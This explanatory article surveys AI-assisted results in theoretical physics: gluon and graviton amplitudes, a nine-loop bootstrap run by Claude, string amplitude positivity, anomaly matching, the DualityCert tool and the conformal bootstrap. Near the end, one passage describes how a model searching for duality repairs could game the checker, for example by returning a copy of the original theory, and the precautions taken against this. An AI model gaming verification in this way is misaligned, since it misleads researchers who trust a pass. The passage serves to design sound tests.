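The Parke–Taylor formula applies to collisions with exactly two negative-helicity gluons. When there is only one, the standard result is that the tree-level amplitude is zero. Each of the n gluons has a polarisation vector, and in every term of the amplitude, each vector appears in a dot product with another polarisation vector or with a momentum. Physicists can choose the vectors so that the dot product of any two is zero. A nonzero term would then need a momentum for each of the n vectors, but the diagrams provide at most n − 2, so every term is zero.

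*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, February 2026) pointed out a gap in this argument. The convenient choice of vectors is impossible when every bracket ⟨ij⟩ is zero. In ordinary spacetime, a second set of brackets, [ij], which use the second spinors, would then be zero as well. But the second set can be nonzero if the momenta are complex numbers, or in Klein space, a mathematical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space, and the amplitude then does not vanish.

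Four academic physicists wrote the paper with OpenAI's Kevin Weil. (One of the four, Alexandru Lupsasca, also works at OpenAI.) They give a recursion for these amplitudes and explicit results for three to six gluons, the last with 32 terms. In a restricted region, where a single negative gluon comes in and decays into positive ones, the four results shrink to short products. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro then conjectured a formula for any number of gluons:

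A = the product, for m from 2 to n − 1, of ½(sg_{m,m+1} + sg_{1,2…m})

Here sg_{m,m+1} is the sign of [m, m+1], either +1 or −1. The other term is the sign of the bracket between gluon 1 and gluons 2 to m taken together. Each factor is therefore −1, 0 or 1, and so is the whole amplitude, apart from standard factors that Guevara and colleagues strip off.

The soft limit is easy to check in this form. When the last gluon's energy goes to zero, the amplitude must become the (n − 1)-gluon amplitude times ½(sg_{n−1,n} + sg_{n,1}). The last factor in the product equals this expression, because conservation of momentum makes sg_{1,2…n−1} equal to sg_{n,1}, and removing the gluon removes only that factor. Guevara and colleagues also checked that certain sums over different gluon orders vanish, and that the answer does not depend on which gluon comes first in the cycle. The last check is weak evidence,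 because gluon 1 has a special role in the formula and they used the symmetry itself to extend the formula to the other cases.

These tests made an error unlikely, and an internal OpenAI model proved the formula. The proof shows that in this region all but one of the terms in the recursion vanish, and that the remaining term equals the formula. The physicists then checked the solution by hand with the Berends–Giele recursion. The proof takes about a page, so their check was probably short by the standards of the field.

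In a February research roundup, Anthropic (2026), a competitor of OpenAI, credits humans with identifying the problem and the model with simplifying and generalising. It argues that the main result is that the amplitude is not zero, and that the paper would have been interesting without the short formula. Fleming and colleagues classify the result as the work of a supervised research assistant. Other physicists have noticed the exception. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) repeats the standard argument that the amplitude is zero and notes that it leaves out this case.

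Gluons are real particles, but no collider can test this formula, because it holds only for complex momenta or in a spacetime with two time dimensions. It may still help explain the structure of the theory.

In March the same five people published a sequel about gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) derives one formula in two ways. The first assumes that an infinite set of symmetries, which earlier work had found in other graviton amplitudes, applies here too, and that the amplitude varies smoothly within a certain region. The symmetries of spacetime alone determine the three-graviton amplitude. Given that amplitude, the assumptions leave only one possible answer for any number n of gravitons, a product of n − 2 simple factors. The second method, a recursion equivalent to adding up the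 Feynman diagrams, gives the same product. With five gravitons, an expression that normally has 44 terms becomes ([21] + [31] + [41])([32] + [42])[43].

The symmetries fix the answer uniquely, but only if they apply, and confirming that they do took the longer calculation. Guevara and colleagues don't know whether the first route works outside the region. They credit GPT-5.2 Pro and an internal OpenAI model with a significant role at every stage but don't say which parts the models did.

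### Nine loops

Tree level is the first approximation. Later ones use diagrams with closed loops, and each extra loop makes the answer more accurate but the calculation much longer. Most calculations stop at two or three loops, and the most precise predictions in particle physics use five, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026).

In August 2026 Matt von Hippel, a science writer who used to work on amplitudes, challenged AI companies in a blog post, *It Only Counts When AI Gets to My Field*. One of the problems he posed was calculating the six-particle amplitude to nine loops in a theory called N = 4 super Yang–Mills. Physicists already had methods that would work in principle but seemed to need far more computing power than a university researcher has. Von Hippel wanted to see whether AI could find a way around that.

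The theory is related to the theory of gluons but has much more symmetry. The problem used its "planar" version, which is simpler still. The theory does not describe any particles in nature, but physicists use it to develop methods because its amplitudes are unusually orderly.

The record at the time was eight loops. Lance Dixon of the SLAC laboratory and collaborators, at times including von Hippel, had worked up to it from three loops over twelve years. They write down every function of the right general type, with unknown coefficients, and then impose the conditions that the amplitude must satisfy, instead of adding up diagrams. For example, when two of the six particles become parallel, the answer has to match a simpler amplitude. Each condition rules out some candidates, and with luck one is left. Physicists call this a bootstrap, and similar reasoning can put bounds on the behaviour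 of matter at critical points.

A bootstrap uses the tests to find the answer. If the list of candidate functions is complete, the conditions are right, and only one function satisfies them, that function must be correct. But a condition used to find the answer can't also test it independently. Mistakes tend to be easy to notice, though. Dixon compares the calculation to building a house of cards, where one wrong sign or faulty line of code brings everything down.

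Two physicists at Anthropic gave the problem to the public model Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Science, the company's system for researchers. According to 新智元, they described the problem in one sentence, told the model they were going to bed, and asked for a progress report every four to six hours. Claude worked for several days and reached nine loops in two ways.

For the first method, the direct bootstrap, Claude wrote its own program in Python. The second followed the route that Dixon's group had taken to eight loops, which relies on a relation called antipodal duality. *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* (Dixon and Li, 2026) describes how this duality connects the six-particle amplitude to a simpler three-particle quantity, a form factor. At nine loops, the form factor at first had 1.85 million unknown coefficients, and there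 were too many equations to fit in memory. Claude used the duality to guess part of the answer and added the symmetries, which reduced the unknowns to 76,000. The conditions left exactly one solution. Claude did the arithmetic with whole numbers, which avoids rounding errors, and could repeat it using different large prime numbers as a check.

The amplitude itself is not short. On just one slice of the possible momenta it has more than 30 billion terms, against 1.67 billion at eight loops. Nobody can read such an answer, so confidence in it has to come from the tests:

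- The two routes agreed on all of the more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients, according to 张 (2026), in *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算*.
- Claude's programs also reproduced the known eight-loop result. Antipov (2026), in *Claude самостоятельно решил задачу квантовой физики за прежним пределом человеческих расчётов*, reports that a random sample of a thousand coefficients matched the published ones exactly.
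- Dixon, who received the result on 1 September, spent two weeks checking it and confirmed that it was right.

The agreement between the two routes is the most informative of these checks. A programming error in one would be very unlikely to produce the same 100,000 numbers as the other. The routes are not completely independent, because one model wrote both programs and both rely on the framework Dixon's group developed. But a mistake in that framework would probably have shown up at lower loops. The comparison also tests the duality at nine loops. Dixon remarked that Claude was checking all of his group's earlier work while he checked its result.

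Some gaps remain. Antipov notes that Anthropic published the results and described the checks but did not publish the programs that Claude wrote for the calculation. Only one calculation produced the full amplitude as a function, although parts of it passed several checks. Von Hippel told the story in a guest post for Anthropic, *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026). In a follow-up on his own blog, *It Got to My Field* (2026), he says that the company paid him for his time and that he has not seen the model's logs. He sees little reason for suspicion, partly because the model is public and other scientists will soon try similar problems.

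On 17 September, eight days before Anthropic's announcement, Song He and two colleagues in China published the nine-loop "symbol", which records most of the amplitude's structure but drops certain constants. They designed the calculation themselves and used GPT-6 to work out some of the conditions. Outsiders can compare their result with Anthropic's.

Each of Claude's routes would have cost an ordinary user between one and two thousand dollars. For the direct bootstrap, about a hundred dollars of that paid for running the Python code for a week on 96 processor cores, and the rest paid for the language model. These figures exclude Dixon's two weeks of work. He took longer to check the result than the main computation had taken, and few other people could have checked it.

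Dixon's group had been trying to use AI for the same purpose. In 2024, Tianji Cai, Dixon and others trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict the whole-number coefficients in these amplitudes, and got more than 98 percent of them right. An exact formula needs every coefficient to be correct, but the group could test any candidate a network proposed. Dixon gave this as one reason he was not heartbroken to see Claude get there first.

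Von Hippel had expected the nine-loop calculation to need a new technique, but it needed only the known method, carried out accurately over several days. The calculation was also smaller than he had thought, so it didn't need the shortcut around computing power that he had hoped to see. He says the result reveals little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs.

Physicists use the same approach on quantum chromodynamics, the theory that describes gluons in nature, but that work is at a much earlier stage. *Bootstrapping two-loop six-gluon amplitudes in QCD* (2026) deals with the same number of particles at two loops.

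### A string amplitude in 26 dimensions

In 1968 Gabriele Veneziano wrote down an amplitude that physicists later recognised as describing collisions of tiny vibrating strings. In suitable units it is

A(s, t) = Γ(−s − 1) Γ(−t − 1) / Γ(−s − t − 2)

where s depends on the energy of the collision, t depends on the energy and the angle, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The amplitude blows up at s = −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each of these values the colliding strings can form a real intermediate particle, whose squared mass is s.

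Near each of these values, physicists can split the amplitude into contributions from intermediate particles of different spin. Factorisation requires each contribution to be a sum of squares. A negative contribution would mean a negative probability.

At s = 1 the quantity to split is (25x² − 1)/8, where x is the cosine of the scattering angle. The contribution from spin 0 is the same in every direction, so it is the average of this expression over all directions. If spacetime has D dimensions, one of them time, then there are D − 1 directions in space, and the average of x² is 1/(D − 1). The spin-0 contribution is therefore

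(26 − D) / (8(D − 1))

which is negative whenever D is greater than 26. A few lines of algebra have ruled out every spacetime with more than 26 dimensions.

They have not shown that 26 dimensions or fewer are allowed, because the same test must also pass at infinitely many other values of s, for every possible spin. String theorists have known since the 1970s that it does, from the no-ghost theorem, but the proof of that theorem relies on the theory of the vibrating string. *Exact All-Level Positivity of the Bosonic Veneziano Amplitude* (Chen and Yin, 2026) proves that the test always passes using Veneziano's formula alone, for any dimension above 3 and up to 26.

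The proof turns infinitely many checks into a finite one. It expresses each contribution in terms of earlier ones, with multipliers that are obviously positive except in the last six steps. For those six, proving positivity reduces to checking the signs of the coefficients in one polynomial with 1,360 terms. A short computer program confirms with exact arithmetic that all the coefficients are positive whole numbers.

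That check is sufficient for the step it covers, but someone still has to read the argument that leads to the polynomial. The no-ghost theorem can be used to check the conclusion but not the proof. Chen and Yin acknowledge "assistance from GPT-5.6 Sol" without giving details. They also say that the polynomial should not yet count as a physical explanation of why the signs are positive.

No experiment has found evidence of strings. This early version of string theory is not a realistic candidate either, because its lowest state, at s = −1, has a negative squared mass, a sign that the theory is unstable. Many physicists still want to know whether consistency conditions alone lead to Veneziano's formula, because that would be an argument for strings that doesn't depend on experiment.

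So far the conditions have not determined the amplitude on their own. *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes* (2026) derives an equation whose general solution contains infinitely many free coefficients. Two further conditions, one on how smoothly the amplitude behaves at low energy and the other on the signs of certain sums, then fix every coefficient. The result is either Veneziano's amplitude or the limit in which the strings shrink to points and become gluons.

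*IR extremality and UV softness in string bootstrap* (2026) proves that Veneziano's amplitude is the only consistent one that minimizes a certain low-energy coefficient, but only by assuming that the amplitude falls off especially fast at very high energies. A known relation between string amplitudes suggested this assumption, so the theorem does not show that someone who had never heard of strings would be forced to discover them.

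## Symmetry and anomaly checks

A symmetry can hold exactly in the classical version of a theory and fail in the quantum version. Physicists call this failure an anomaly. They can calculate its size exactly, often by adding a few fractions, even in theories where they can calculate little else. Anomaly checks are therefore among the easiest in physics, and they provide much of the evidence for some proposals about strongly interacting particles.

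The consequences of an anomaly depend on the kind of symmetry. A gauge symmetry relates different descriptions of the same situation, such as two choices for the arbitrary part of a gluon's polarisation vector. If a gauge symmetry fails, the predictions depend on the arbitrary choice and some probabilities come out negative, so the contributions to a gauge anomaly must sum to zero. A global symmetry relates physically different situations, such as a laboratory before and after a rotation. An anomaly in a global symmetry is harmless, and physicists can use its size to compare theories.

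Anomalies come from fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons and quarks. The relevant Feynman diagram is a triangle, with a fermion running around it and a force attached at each corner. Each fermion contributes the product of its charges under the three forces, with opposite signs for left-handed and right-handed fermions. To account for the sign, physicists usually replace each right-handed particle with its left-handed antiparticle, which has the opposite charge.

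### Adding up the Standard Model

Hypercharge is a relative of electric charge. With hypercharge at all three corners of the triangle, the cubes of the fermions' hypercharges must add up to zero. With hypercharge at one corner and gravity at the other two, the hypercharges themselves must add up to zero. One generation of particles, the lightest set, gives these sums:

| Left-handed particles | Number | Hypercharge | Sum | Sum of cubes |
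|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up and down quarks | 6 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/36 |
| Up antiquarks | 3 | −2/3 | −2 | −32/36 |
| Down antiquarks | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/36 |
| Electron and neutrino | 2 | −1/2 | −1 | −9/36 |
| Positron | 1 | 1 | 1 | 36/36 |
| Total | 15 | | 0 | 0 |

The cubes of the hypercharges must also add up to zero, which is a harder test. Without the quarks and antiquarks, the hypercharges would still add up to zero, but their cubes would add up to 3/4. The quarks and antiquarks contribute −3/4, so a consistent theory with these charges and no other fermions must contain both quarks and leptons.

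Many other theories also pass. Suppose there is a right-handed neutrino, a hypothetical particle that could explain why the known neutrinos are so light. It has no hypercharge, so the sums in the table stay the same. Another charge, baryon number minus lepton number, is 1/3 for quarks, −1 for electrons and neutrinos, and the opposite for their antiparticles. With the extra neutrino, every particle in the list has an antiparticle to cancel it, so this charge and its cube both add up to zero. The sums that mix it with hypercharge also vanish. For example, the sum of hypercharge squared times the new charge is 1/18 − 8/18 − 2/18 − 9/18 + 18/18 = 0. A mixture of the two charges in any proportion therefore passes.

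Allanach, Davighi and Melville (2018), in *An Anomaly-free Atlas*, worked out which charges the known particles could have under an additional force. The charges must satisfy six anomaly conditions, each requiring a sum over the particles to vanish. For a single generation without a right-handed neutrino, only multiples of hypercharge satisfy them. Adding a right-handed neutrino also allows any combination of hypercharge and baryon-minus-lepton number. Three generations with independent charges have eighteen charges but the same six conditions, so the team wrote a program to list the solutions up to a chosen maximum charge. Theorists can also add any number of new particles whose left-handed and right-handed versions have the same charges, because these contribute nothing to the sums.

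A failed sum doesn't always rule a theory out, either. Most theories are approximations that hold only up to some energy, and heavier particles (or, in string theory, the Green–Schwarz mechanism) may cancel an anomaly that appears at low energies. For example, if physicists leave the top quark out of a Standard Model calculation because it is too heavy to matter, the anomalies of the remaining particles no longer cancel. Preskill (1991) looked for the precise conditions under which anomalies must cancel in such approximations. Allanach and colleagues still recommend requiring cancellation, partly because it is often impossible to find heavy particles that would cancel a given anomaly, and partly because the Standard Model's own anomalies cancel without anything added.

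### Matching two descriptions of the same physics

In 1980 Gerard 't Hooft showed that anomalies in global symmetries are useful too. If a theory has a global symmetry with an anomaly, we can turn it into a gauge symmetry with an extremely weak force by adding fermions that feel only this force and have charges that cancel the anomaly. The enlarged theory is consistent, so it must also be consistent at low energies, where the original particles may have bound together into different ones. The added fermions still contribute the same amount to the anomaly there. Unless the symmetry breaks, the other massless particles must therefore have the same anomaly as the original particles.

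The same reasoning applies to dualities. If two theories describe the same physics, their global anomalies must agree, however different their equations look.

In *Electric-Magnetic Duality in Supersymmetric Non-Abelian Gauge Theories* (1994), Nathan Seiberg proposed that two different theories behave identically at long distances, and used anomaly checks to support this surprising claim. Both theories are supersymmetric, meaning that each fermion is paired with a boson, the other class of particle. The "electric" theory has quarks in N_c colours and N_f flavours. The "magnetic" theory has different quarks, in N_f − N_c colours and N_f flavours, and N_f² colourless particles called mesons. When N_f is between 3N_c/2 and 3N_c, both are interacting theories, and one tends to be harder to calculate with when the other is easier.

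It takes one line to match the simplest anomaly. Mixing the flavours of quark among themselves is a global symmetry. In the electric theory its anomaly is N_c, because each flavour comes in N_c colours. In the magnetic theory the mesons contribute N_f, and the quarks, which respond to the mixing in the opposite way, contribute −(N_f − N_c). The total is

N_f − (N_f − N_c) = N_c

Another symmetry assigns each particle an R-charge. For quarks and mesons, the fermion's R-charge is one lower than that of its boson partner. Gluinos, the fermion partners of gluons, have an R-charge of 1. With three colours and five flavours, the magnetic theory has two colours. The fermions contribute as follows:

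| Theory | Fermions | Number | R-charge | Sum | Sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric | Quarks | 30 | −3/5 | −18 | −6.48 |
| | Gluinos | 8 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| | Total | | | −10 | 1.52 |
| Magnetic | Quarks | 20 | −2/5 | −8 | −1.28 |
| | Mesons' partners | 25 | −1/5 | −5 | −0.20 |
| | Gluinos | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| | Total | | | −10 | 1.52 |

Seiberg listed six matches of this kind, all of which hold for any number of colours and flavours in the range. He also checked that the two theories still matched after corresponding changes to each. For example, giving one electric quark a large mass removes a flavour without changing the number of colours. The dual of the resulting theory should have one fewer flavour and one fewer colour, and the corresponding change to the magnetic theory produces this. However, he wrote that he could not prove a central assumption about how the theories behave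 across the whole range, and he relied on the consistency of the overall picture.

A later and stronger test compares the superconformal index, which counts certain states of a theory, with a plus sign for bosons and a minus sign for fermions. The index should be the same for both members of a dual pair. *Constraints on the R-charges of Free Bound States from the Römelsberger Index* (Gerchkovitz, 2013) reports that physicists had computed it for many pairs and it had always matched. For Seiberg's theories, the match depends on difficult identities between integrals, which mathematicians had proved only a few years before physicists needed them. The duality is still unproven, but few physicists would expect so many tests to agree by accident.

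### Matches that mislead

In 1994 Kenneth Intriligator, Seiberg and Stephen Shenker studied a supersymmetric theory with a single matter field, Q, which has four components. Its low-energy behavior was unclear. One possibility was that everything binds together, leaving a single massless composite made of four Qs. The fermions in Q have R-charge −2/5 and there are three gluinos, so the original anomaly is 4 × (−2/5) + 3 = 7/5, which equals the R-charge of the composite's fermion. The sums of the cubed charges also match, since 4 × (−8/125) + 3 = 343/125 = (7/5)³.

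Intriligator's *IR Free or Interacting?* (2005) quotes a description of this match as "too miraculous to be a coincidence". The match mattered because, if the composite picture was right, a small change to the theory would make it the simplest known example of a theory in which supersymmetry breaks by itself. The alternative was that the particles never form free composites and keep interacting at all distances.

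Doubts about the match grew when Brodie, Cho and Intriligator found an infinite family of theories in which the same kind of evidence supports a wrong conclusion (*Misleading Anomaly Matchings?*, 1998). These theories have the gauge group SO(N) and one matter field S, a symmetric N × N matrix whose diagonal entries sum to zero. The obvious composites are the traces of S², S³, and so on up to S^N.

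For N = 5, S has 14 components whose fermions have R-charge −3/7, and there are 10 gluinos with R-charge 1, so the charges add up to −6 + 10 = 4. The fermions in the four composites have R-charges 1/7, 5/7, 9/7 and 13/7, which also add up to 4. The cubes of the charges add up to 3052/343 for both sets of fermions. Brodie and colleagues then checked a discrete symmetry, one with a finite number of steps, and the anomaly that had to match there also matched.

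They gave three arguments that the composites cannot be the whole answer. First, the theory has a continuous set of possible ground states, and in some of them gluons stay massless. Those states extend to the point where the anomalies match, so massless gluons should be present there as well. Second, if S is given a large mass, it drops out and leaves a well-understood theory with N − 2 supersymmetric ground states, whereas the composite picture predicts none. Third, more general changes to the theory produce a variety of phases that free composites could not account for.

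The match in these theories has a mathematical explanation. Replacing 2N with −N in the anomaly formulas of a related Sp(2N) gauge theory, in which composites do form, gives the anomalies of the SO(N) theory. This identity guarantees that the anomalies also match in the SO(N) theory, whether or not composites form there.

The question about the four-component field took longer to settle. In 2005 Intriligator proposed a criterion that favoured the interacting alternative, but he called the matter unsettled. In *On the ISS model of dynamical SUSY breaking* (2010), Vartanov computed the index. Its expansion begins with 1 for the original theory but with −1/(pq)^(1/5) for the composite, where p and q are bookkeeping variables. The index also failed to match in the SO(N) theories. Vartanov had to assume that the index stays the same from high to low energies. Gerchkovitz then argued that one important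 way this assumption could fail cannot occur, and proved that free composites in theories like these must have R-charges between 0 and 2. The boson in the proposed composite has an R-charge of 12/5, which rules it out. This proof that the original match was misleading came almost twenty years after the match itself, which had taken a few lines of arithmetic.

Even a test designed for low-energy behaviour can miss some of these cases. *A Conjectured Bound on Accidental Symmetries* (2011) proposes an inequality between the high-energy and low-energy versions of a theory. The composite picture of the SO(N) theories violates this inequality for N from 5 to 20 but satisfies it at N = 21, where the picture is also wrong.

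Physicists have fewer tools for theories without supersymmetry, and some disputes are still open. One concerns chiral gauge theories, in which forces act differently on left-handed and right-handed particles, as in the Standard Model. The simplest examples have N_c colours and N_c + 4 flavours. *Confinement without symmetry breaking in chiral gauge theories* (2026) shows that composites of three fermions reproduce all the anomalies of one such theory. The flavour anomaly, for instance, is N_c for the original particles and (N_c + 4) − 4 = N_c for the composites.

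For a larger family with additional fermions, *Strong anomaly and phases of chiral gauge theories* (2021) argues that the corresponding composites cannot be right, because a subtler anomaly in the original theory is missing at low energies. *Chiral Gauge Dynamics* (2022) still considers them plausible when there are few additional fermions. It also says that anomalies are not enough to choose between the candidates for the simplest theories, so someone has to work out how the particles behave.

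Physicists are still developing new anomaly tests. Anber (2025), in *Anomalies on ALE spaces and phases of gauge theory*, calculated what happens when a theory is placed on a curved space whose distant edge has an unusual shape. Several sets of composites that had passed the standard tests failed this one. The result depends on the assumption that no new physics appears at the edge of the space, which Anber considers reasonable.

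### DualityCert

Yu's DualityCert, released in July 2026, automates some of these tests for Seiberg duality. No proof-checking software has a formal version of the duality, as far as Yu knows, although Lean has checked the Seiberg–Witten solution of a related theory from stated assumptions. The program takes two theories, each a network of gauge groups connected by matter fields, and runs four families of tests:

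- Gauge anomalies must cancel within each theory, and global anomalies must match between the two.
- Every term in the superpotential, the expression that specifies the interactions, must respect the gauge symmetries and have a total R-charge of 2.
- The central charge, a rough measure of how much a theory contains, must be the same for both.
- The simplest composites, up to a certain length, must correspond.

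A pair gets a certificate if it passes at least one test and fails none, but the certificate is not a proof. The full list has 23 tests. For a typical correct pair, the program gets a result for 11 of them and records the rest as unknown, inapplicable or not yet written.

Two of the four families overlap. The central charge is (3/32) × (3 × the sum of cubed R-charges − the sum of R-charges), and the program uses the R-charges that came with the claim, so if those two sums match, the central charges must match too. Yu warns that a true duality does not strictly have to pass the composite test, because the test sometimes compares composites by the number of fields they contain, which a duality can change.

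Yu made the 145 damaged claims that the language models had to repair by taking certified dual pairs and introducing one error into the second theory of each. Of these claims, 38 have a missing superpotential term, 13 have a reversed sign, 52 have a wrong R-charge and 42 have a gauge group of the wrong size. Yu committed to the analysis before the main experiment began, so he could not choose the most flattering comparison afterwards.

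Letting a model try up to five times, and telling it only that the last attempt had failed, roughly doubled the success rate for both models, adding 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-Chat and 7.1 for Qwen-Plus. Telling the model which tests had failed added another 8.7 points for Qwen-Plus but had no detectable effect on DeepSeek-Chat.

Yu also compared two ways of using eleven attempts. One was eleven independent tries. The other was a staged strategy of one try, then up to five retries without details, then up to five with the names of the failed tests. The staged strategy did worse by 10.3 points for DeepSeek-Chat and 9 points for MiniMax-M2.5, but better by 14.7 points for Qwen-Plus.

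Judging from the figures, the staged strategy succeeded about 32 percent of the time on each of the first two models. The result reversed because the independent tries worked far better for DeepSeek-Chat than for Qwen-Plus. Perhaps Qwen-Plus tends to repeat the same wrong repair unless something in the prompt changes, but the experiment can't establish the cause.

Yu also tried DeepSeek-Chat on 120 claims with two errors each. The best strategy repaired 8 claims, just under 7 percent, and the best in a second round repaired 3. A model that fixes one of the two errors usually still fails, so it gets little sign of partial progress. These were exploratory runs, and newer models might do much better.

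### How much a pass should count

How much a match should raise confidence depends on how often wrong proposals also match. A random list of composites would almost never give 3052/343, but physicists choose composites with the right symmetries, and hidden identities like the one behind the SO(N) theories can then make the numbers agree even for a wrong proposal. Brodie and colleagues describe their family of theories as a rare exception, so a match is still good evidence, though much weaker than the odds against a random match would imply.

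Several matches can also amount to one piece of evidence. *Anomaly Matching Conditions and the Moduli Space of Supersymmetric Gauge Theories* (Dotti and Manohar, 1997) proved a theorem that derives anomaly matching from the geometry of a theory's ground states. Where the theorem applies, checking each anomaly adds little to a check of the geometry. *Continuous and discrete global anomalies and the null-cone of supersymmetric gauge theories* (Dotti, 2002) showed that anomalies of discrete symmetries do not follow from those of continuous symmetries, so they provide an independent test, though even this test missed the error in the SO(N) theories.

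Passing an anomaly check is even weaker evidence if an AI system searched for proposals that pass. Anomaly conditions are polynomial equations, and a computer can generate solutions to them indefinitely, as Allanach and colleagues showed with their program. Physicists also used tests to find the nine-loop amplitude, but those tests left exactly one candidate. Anomaly conditions usually leave many, so satisfying them is little reason to believe a theory that was found by searching for solutions.

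A system designed to pass tests may also find a solution that nobody wanted. In DualityCert, the easiest way to pass every matching test is to return a copy of the first theory, since any theory is equivalent to itself. Yu's program rejects exact copies. It also gives the model only the names of the failed tests, not the sizes of the mismatches, so the model can't just adjust a number until the mismatch disappears. For 111 of the 145 claims, the final check covers longer composites than the check on the model's earlier attempts, and for the other 34 the two checks are the same.

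These precautions make the tests harder to exploit, but they can't make up for missing tests. DualityCert doesn't handle SO(N) theories, but if someone extended it to them with the same four families of tests, it would probably certify the false claim that Brodie and colleagues exposed. The anomalies match, the central charges follow from the anomalies, there is no superpotential to check, and physicists chose the composites to correspond. The arguments that exposed the error involved changing the theory, for instance by adding a mass, and Yu lists "deformation checks" of this kind as not implemented.

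The index would have caught the error too. DualityCert can compute its first terms, but only if a user turns the test on, and it was off in Yu's experiment. A researcher could leave the index out of the search and apply it only to the final candidates, so that they face at least one test that the system had not used to select them.

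## The bootstrap: constraints that bound or fix an answer

The conformal bootstrap applies the approach behind the nine-loop amplitude to matter at a critical point, where consistency conditions can narrow the answer much further than anomaly matching does. It has produced some of the most precise numbers in quantum field theory, and when it rules something out, other people can check why.

### Critical points

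Heating a magnet weakens it, and at a certain temperature its magnetism disappears. At this temperature, called the critical point, the magnet contains patches of every size in which the atoms are aligned, so a magnified picture of it looks statistically the same as the original. Physicists describe the magnet at this point with a conformal field theory, a quantum field theory that stays the same when distances are rescaled, even if the rescaling varies from place to place, as long as angles don't change.

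The standard example is the Ising model, a grid of arrows that each point up or down, with a lower energy when neighbouring arrows point the same way. Nobody has solved it exactly in three dimensions.

The main quantities to calculate are scaling dimensions. At the critical point, the correlation between the local magnetisation σ at two points a distance r apart is proportional to 1/r^(2Δ_σ), where Δ_σ is the scaling dimension of σ. The local energy ε likewise has a scaling dimension Δ_ε. Physicists call these local quantities operators. There are infinitely many of them, and each has a scaling dimension and a spin, which describes how it behaves under rotation.

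### Crossing and positive coefficients

From far away, two σ's that are close together look like a sum of single operators, each multiplied by a coefficient λ. To find the correlation between four σ's, we can combine 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, or 2 with 3 and 4 with 1. Both must give the same answer. This is the crossing equation, and with everything on one side it has the form

F₀ + λ₁²F₁ + λ₂²F₂ + … = 0

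Each F is a known function once we know Δ_σ and the dimension and spin of its operator. F₀ belongs to the trivial operator, whose coefficient is 1. The other coefficients, dimensions and spins are unknown.

There are far too many unknowns to solve for, but unitarity provides one more fact. A theory is unitary if its probabilities are never negative, and the λ's are then real numbers, so their squares cannot be negative. (For a magnet, the corresponding property is called reflection positivity.)

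Physicists turn the crossing equation into a list of ordinary equations by taking derivatives at one symmetric point, up to some order. They then make an assumption, for example that no operator has a dimension below a certain value, and look for a linear functional, which is a list of multipliers, one for each equation. They multiply each equation by its multiplier and add the results. The equations require this sum to be zero, so if the first term is positive and no other term can be negative, no theory satisfies the assumption.

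### A toy version

Take just two equations. Let v₀ = (1, −1) and v(Δ) = (−1, Δ), and require

v₀ + p₁v(Δ₁) + p₂v(Δ₂) + … = 0

with every p positive. Could every Δ be at least 2? Multiply the first equation by 2 and the second by 1, then add. The v₀ term gives 2 − 1 = 1, and each v(Δ) gives −2 + Δ, which is zero or more. The total is at least 1, so the answer is no.

The functional (2, 1) takes some searching to find. For example, (3, 1) fails because it gives −1 on v(2), and (1, 1) fails because it gives 0 on v₀. Checking (2, 1) takes only arithmetic, however it was found. A better search gives a stronger result. The functional (1.5, 1) shows that the Δ's can't all be 1.5 or more, and continuing in this way shows that the smallest Δ is at most 1. No functional can improve on that bound, because a single term with Δ = 1 and p = 1 solves both equations.

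Chiang and Poland (2026), in *Conformal Bootstrap Unblocked*, derive a real bound that is short enough to follow by hand. In a theory with only one dimension, the correlation of four identical operators of dimension Δ_φ depends on a single number z between 0 and 1. It has the form G(z) = 1 + a₁z^Δ₁ + a₂z^Δ₂ + …, where unitarity makes every a positive, and the crossing equation is

(1 − z)^(2Δ_φ) G(z) = z^(2Δ_φ) G(1 − z)

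Let M_k be the sum of aΔ^k z^Δ over all the terms after the 1, at z = ½. Taking the first and third derivatives of the crossing equation there gives

M₃ = (6Δ_φ + 3)M₂ − 2Δ_φ(4Δ_φ + 3)M₁

The ratio r = M₂/M₁ is a weighted average of the dimensions, so it is at least as large as the smallest one. M₃/M₂ is also an average, but it gives more weight to large dimensions, so it is at least r. Dividing the equation by M₂ and using this fact gives

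(r − 2Δ_φ)(r − 4Δ_φ − 3) ≤ 0

Therefore r is at most 4Δ_φ + 3, and so is the smallest dimension. The best possible bound is 2Δ_φ + 1, and Chiang and Poland get much closer to it by using more derivatives and a computer. In two and three dimensions, their method also reproduces a sharp corner that earlier bootstrap bounds had at the Ising model.

### The three-dimensional Ising model

Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*, applied the method to correlations of σ, ε and the stress tensor, which describes the flow of energy and momentum. They tested pairs of values for Δ_σ and Δ_ε and excluded all those outside an "island" 40 to 50 times smaller than the previous one. In the table, the digits in brackets are the uncertainty in the last digits. The last two rows are the critical exponents η = 2Δ_σ − 1 and ν = 1/(3 − Δ_ε), which experimenters usually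 report.

| Quantity | Bootstrap | Monte Carlo simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Δ_σ | 0.518148806(24) | 0.518142(20) |
| Δ_ε | 1.41262528(29) | 1.41265(13) |
| η | 0.036297612(48) | 0.036284(40) |
| ν | 0.62997097(12) | 0.62998(5) |

The bootstrap and Monte Carlo simulation agree, and the bootstrap's errors are about 400 to 800 times smaller. Monte Carlo randomly samples the actual grid of arrows, so the agreement is a strong check on both methods. Laboratory measurements on fluids and magnets also give ν close to 0.63, but usually to only two or three digits.

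The bootstrap never uses the grid of arrows. To single out the Ising model, Chang and colleagues had to assume several things about its operators:

- The theory is conformal and unitary, and it is unchanged by a reflection or by flipping every arrow.
- σ and ε are the only operators with spin 0 and a dimension below 3.
- After the stress tensor, the next operator of spin 2 with the same symmetries has a dimension of at least 4. The best estimate is about 5.5.
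- In all other cases, an operator's dimension exceeds its spin by at least 1.000001.
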